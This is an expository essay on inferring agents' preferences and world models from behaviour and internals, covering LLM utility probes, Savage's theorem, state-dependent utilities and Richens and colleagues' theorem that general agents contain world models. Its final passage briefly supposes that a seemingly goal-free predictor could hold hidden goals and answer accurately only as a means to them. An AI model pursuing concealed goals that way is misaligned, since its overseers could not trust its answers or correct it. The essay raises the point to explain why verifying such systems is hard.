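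A mismatch could also arise because the original answers mixed beliefs with preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to separate the two by asking a model for its probabilities and its decision, then working out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for that decision to be the best one. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient whenever it gives a disease a probability above 0.2. At 0.2, the expected harm is the same whether or not the patient is treated, so 0.2 × (harm of missing the disease) = 0.8 × (harm of needless treatment). The model is acting as if missing the disease were four times as bad as needless treatment. This method fits preferences to decisions, though in these studies the decisions are still answers to questions.

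### Does anything inside compute a utility?

Different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a utility function that fits a model's choices does not show how the model makes them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to estimate each outcome's utility from activity inside the network. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they predicted the model's choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to its answers did.

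A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. A stronger test is to change the network's activity and see whether its choices change. According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), adding or subtracting a certain pattern of activity, called a preference vector, controls which of two tasks a model chooses. A random pattern of the same strength has no effect. If both tasks are harmless, subtracting enough of the vector from one makes the model choose the other every time, while adding it to one makes the model only slightly more likely to choose that task. The vector influences the choice about as strongly when one of the tasks is harmful.

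It is less clear whose preferences the network represents. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician, it gave that politician's preferences. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. To predict what different people write, a language model has to represent what they want. The utilities that a probe finds may therefore be part of its world model, as knowledge of what the character it is playing would choose. Training it as an assistant gives it one character to play by default. That character's preferences could still guide its actions, although Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that they often don't.

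Further training can change the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a smaller model to give the answers the assembly preferred. The smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. These figures measure the model's stated preferences, and the researchers did not test whether the training also changed how it carries out tasks.

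## What behaviour reveals about an agent's goals and its model

Probes and preference vectors require access to the activity inside a network. Most people who use an AI system don't have that access, and nobody has much access to the activity inside other people's brains. Without that access, an observer can only watch what an agent does and try to infer what it wants and what it expects to happen.

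*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) places an agent's goal, its environment and its policy at the corners of a triangle. Planning uses a goal and a model of the environment to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer the goal. The paper adds the third case, in which an observer uses the policy and the goals to infer a model of the environment. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so an observer who knows only the policy doesn't have enough information to use any of them.

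### The same bets from different beliefs

Savage's theorem seems to get around this, because it turns an agent's preferences among acts into both a probability function and a utility function. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. If utility can depend on the state, the expected utility of an act *f* is

EU(f) = Σ_s P(s) · U(s, f(s)),

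where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state *s*. Now pick any positive number a(s) for each state, and let

P′(s) = a(s) · P(s) / Z
U′(s, x) = U(s, x) / a(s),

where Z is the sum of a(s) · P(s) over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In every term of the sum, a(s) cancels. The new expected utility of each act is the old one divided by Z, so all the acts stay in the same order.

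Suppose Clara thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow, and a dollar is worth 1 to her in either case. A bet that pays $6 if it rains is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 to her, and a bet that pays $10 if it is sunny is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If *a* is 4 for rain and 1 for sunshine, Z is 2.5 and the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A dollar is now worth 0.25 if it rains and still worth 1 if it is sunny. The rain bet is therefore worth 0.8 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.2 and the sunshine bet 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2, so both values have fallen by the same factor. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of rain, and values a dollar a quarter as much when it rains as when it is sunny, would make the same bets as Clara.

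Savage's conditions allow this second description. They require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and dividing the utilities by four doesn't change their order. The theorem gives beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 because it uses a utility function that is the same in every state. Using such a function is a convention, since Clara's bets don't show that her utilities are the same in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) also makes the point that choices do not identify beliefs, even when a state-independent utility function fits the choices.

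The convention can give wrong answers about people who care which state is actual. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), a later version of that paper, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed. She gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. Suppose a dollar would then be worth three times as much to her. When she bets, she weighs recovery at 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and continued paralysis at 0.9. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 25 per cent chance, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25.

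The mathematician Robert Aumann and Savage discussed a similar case in their letters, and Savage admitted that "the problem is serious". The fix for cold drinks doesn't help the observer. It would treat a dollar with a healthy husband and a dollar with a paralysed husband as different outcomes, but nobody can offer the woman a bet that pays a dollar with a healthy husband if he stays paralysed. The observer therefore cannot compare the two utilities separately from her probabilities.

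Some theorists think the choice between the two descriptions doesn't matter, because both predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. An investor who asks an expert about house prices wants a forecast, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

Tsakas's solution is to ask about something that the woman has no stake in. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial, and she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which of the two he got. Bets on the placebo, made separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't, will therefore reveal her true probabilities. Say these are 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. If *q* is her overall probability that he recovers during the trial, then

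0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.5,

so *q* is 0.25. Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability of the placebo, gives 0.1. A placebo does nothing, so this is also her probability that he would recover without any trial. The observer can now go back to her original bets and work out that she values money three times as much if he recovers.

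A suitable drug trial will rarely exist, but Tsakas suggests that a doctor's prediction would also work if the woman knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan. The method still relies on an assumption that her bets can't confirm, and which could fail if, for example, she cares about the drug itself because of its side effects. However, the observer can choose the trial or the doctor with this in mind, but has no control over whether the woman cares about her husband's health.

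### Mistakes or preferences

The agents in Savage's theory always choose what is best by their own standards. People forget things, miscalculate and give in to temptation, so an observer also has to decide which of their choices are mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Even then, many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For instance, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Researchers can rule out many candidates by watching an optimal agent in several environments.

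An agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal its goals if the agent may be irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills, biases and lapses. The observer knows the person's policy π and how the world works, and looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function has a planner that fits, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is.

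Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every afternoon. He might like cake and plan well, or he might want to lose weight but have a weak will. He might also hate cake and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Each of these explanations could fit everything he ever does.

The explanation that he hates cake seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate it. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it, much as AIXI does for environments. Putting a minus sign in front of both the man's true planner and his true reward function turns them into their opposites, which makes the program hardly any longer and leaves the behaviour the same.

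Some explanations may even be simpler than the true one:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always follows the man's policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the man would do, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the man would do, 0 for anything else |

All of these consist of the man's policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The true explanation also has to specify which of the man's choices are mistakes. The policy doesn't contain this information, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation to be longer.

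They call this part of their argument semi-formal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Their claim is about "reasonable" languages, a term that has no generally accepted definition.

A machine that tries to help a person could do badly if it picks the wrong reward function. Whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with all of the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

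People often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that a machine would need similar assumptions because it can't derive them from behaviour. One such assumption might be that the man is sincere when he says he regrets the cake. Researchers who fit utilities to language models' answers make a similar assumption when they treat inconsistent answers as random variation around stable preferences.

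Behaviour also can't show whether a goal refers to the hidden world or to the agent's own observations. Hibbard's agent scores histories by the hidden states it infers. Another agent could have the same scores built in, one for each history, without inferring anything, and it would make the same choices. The two agents would differ only if someone replaced the model inside Hibbard's agent, because that would change its scores but not the built-in ones.

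### Reading a model from an agent's bets

An observer who sets the agent's goals doesn't have to infer them, and can use the agent's choices to learn about its model instead. Richens and colleagues' theorem, which is about this situation, implies that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to the world without representing it, because the world is its own best model.

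The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. At each step the agent receives the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in a fixed sequence, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine in twelve steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

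Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The agent's preferences need not meet Savage's conditions.

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes slips on an icy step, and an observer wants to know its probability P of getting across. She tells the robot to turn left or right and then attempt the step ten times. If it turns left, its task is to get across at most *k* times, and if it turns right, its task is to get across more than *k* times. The turn doesn't affect the ice and only shows which task the robot has chosen.

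The robot can't control how many attempts succeed, so it should choose the more likely task. If P is 0.7, the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, and the probability of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect robot will therefore turn right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7. The observer sees it switch when *k* reaches 7 out of ten attempts, so she estimates P as 0.7. She needs only the robot's first move for each value of *k*, so the robot never has to cross the ice.

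A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely task only if that task is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. Neither choice in this example is that close, so the robot switches at the same point. With more attempts, the two tasks are almost equally likely for more values of *k*, and the robot may switch a few steps early or late. But a few successes out of a thousand change the estimate less than one out of ten does.

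Each attempt adds two subgoals, reaching the step and then crossing or slipping, and the turn adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. The observer can ask similar questions about every combination of state, action and next state. The errors in her estimates P̂ satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the probability P is 0.5, the goal depth *n* is 101 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of P. The estimate is just as accurate for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 901, so even an unreliable agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 allow an error of nearly 0.005, almost five times P.

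Richens and colleagues also say that when δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. In the formula, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, even for a perfect agent. Their proof shows that both results are correct. The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any *n* and δ but often gives a looser bound than necessary. The faster rate comes from a bell curve, which closely approximates the distribution of the number of successes in many attempts unless P is very near 0 or 1. At a depth of 10,001, with P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.0075, while the bell curve gives about 0.001.

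Clara's bets were ambiguous because her utility might depend on the weather. The theorem avoids this problem because the observer chooses the goal and the agent either achieves it or doesn't. No hidden utilities can then offset the probabilities. The limit on the failure rate also excludes planners that systematically choose the worst option. This limit is the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs.

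We can fit the probabilities and utilities of Savage's theorem even to an agent that picks every action at random and has learned nothing about the world. The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the real probabilities of the environment, since the agent couldn't be so successful without them. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same questions recover that model, including its mistakes.

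People often cite an older result, the good regulator theorem, for a similar conclusion. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. This fixed way of responding is supposed to be the model, but it could be the same response in every state. A heater that is always on would count as a model of a room if staying on kept the temperature steadiest.

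An agent with only immediate goals may have no model. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent has to reach each goal at the next step, one can't infer the size of any probability from its choices, even if they are perfect. A robot that has one move to reach a door only needs to know which direction is more likely to work. It will go left if left works 90 per cent of the time and right 80 per cent, and also if the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Its choices would even be optimal in a world where all its actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

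### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five different states. The agents explored at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw, and planned with it. The researchers then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simplified set of questions. The average errors were as follows:

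| Greatest depth of the questions | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked quite well for the experienced agents, whose average failure rate was low.

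Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely helped, probably because the agents' own models weren't any more accurate. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. With that many tries, its estimate of a probability of 0.2 will typically be off by about 0.03.

The experiment shows that the questions can uncover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether agents that learn without an explicit model acquire one anyway, which is the more surprising part of the theorem. The method would also be hard to apply to a large system. This small environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, each needing its own series of questions, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions.

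### Agents that randomize or cannot see the state

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. Two papers from 2026 remove these restrictions.

Random choices make the observer's job harder. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between left and right will succeed at least half as often as a perfect robot, but the observer learns nothing from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The observer then looks at which way the robot is more likely to turn for each *k*. The guarantee is weaker than before. With P at 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.12.

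For agents that don't randomize, Cifuentes also found simpler questions, which compare only two sequences at a time, such as one success and several slips in a row. By contrast, a choice between at most six successes and more than six involves all 1,024 possible sequences of ten successes and slips. If a perfect robot prefers to aim for one success rather than four slips in a row, but prefers three slips in a row to one success, P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. An agent thus needs a model even to be competent at this much narrower set of goals. The error also shrinks faster as the questions get deeper, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

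Cifuentes's result for agents that randomize also holds if they can't see the state. Because the theory sets no time limit, even a robot with no sensors can wander at random until it has tried to cross an icy step ten times, though it will never find out whether it succeeded. The only decision it has to get right is the first turn, and for that it needs to know P.

As Cifuentes notes, this works only because the goals refer to the true states. If the goals refer to observations, as AIXI's goal does, a robot that always observes the same thing can succeed without knowing anything about the world.

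*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with goals about observations, and limits the agent's average failure rate instead of its worst. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. Simple bets for or against reveal little, since an agent that gives the observation a probability of 0.6 makes the same bet as one that gives it 0.9. The observer can learn more by offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet when that chance is 0.55, but not when it is 0.65, its probability is between the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures utilities in much the same way.

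Nayebi also proves that an agent with a low failure rate must remember whatever affects its bets. Suppose a robot sees the same closed door twice, once just after hearing somebody turn the key. The door opens with probability 0.1 after that sound and 0.9 without it. A robot that remembers the sound can win 90 per cent of its bets on the door, while one that treats the two occasions alike wins only half on average, however it bets.

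### What a capable agent may still lack

The theorem requires competence at many goals, including some that nobody would want, such as slipping on a step exactly four times. As Nayebi points out, an agent doesn't have to make distinctions that its goals never test. An agent with one fixed goal may therefore need a much poorer model. The CoinRun agents did well in training without learning to look for the coin, and MuZero's model only has to be value equivalent to the real game for the reward it was trained on. An observer also couldn't test these agents on the theorem's goals, because neither takes a goal as input.

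Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but the agent does not have to plan with that model. An enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every history would meet their conditions, although no part of it predicts anything. A designer who wanted to define a new goal on the agent's model would have to extract the model first and then build a planner to use it.

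The extracted model is also limited to the observer's own terms. She asks about states she can name, and the agent already responds correctly to goals stated in those terms. The method can't reveal concepts that the agent has and she lacks, and it doesn't solve Arbital's problem of finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model. An agent that could reliably follow the instruction "make diamonds" would already have the connection between the word and the world that the designer of the diamond maximizer is looking for.

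An agent can also be competent at every goal in an environment without knowing what causes what. Suppose the porch lamp and the hall light always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the light or the other way round. But if an electrician disconnects one of them, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the other will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

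### A world model without goals

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead proposed Scientist AI, a world model that would make predictions but have no goals of its own. Richens and colleagues class it as a passive oracle, a type of system that people propose because they consider agents inherently unsafe.

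Their theorem doesn't rule out a system that has a world model but no goals, because it shows only that competence at many goals requires a model. But an accurate model makes it easy to build an agent, because a planner can use it to find a good policy for any well-defined goal without more experience of the environment. Someone who asks Scientist AI to predict the results of fifty plans, and then carries out the best one, has combined its world model with her own preferences. A program could do the same automatically, with any goal its programmer chose.

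Researchers would also find it difficult to confirm from the system's answers that it has no goals. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a pure predictor's answers are equally consistent with a planner that gets a reward for giving exactly those answers, or one that wants something else and gives accurate answers as a means to it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to examine the system's internals or make assumptions about what kind of planner its training is likely to produce.
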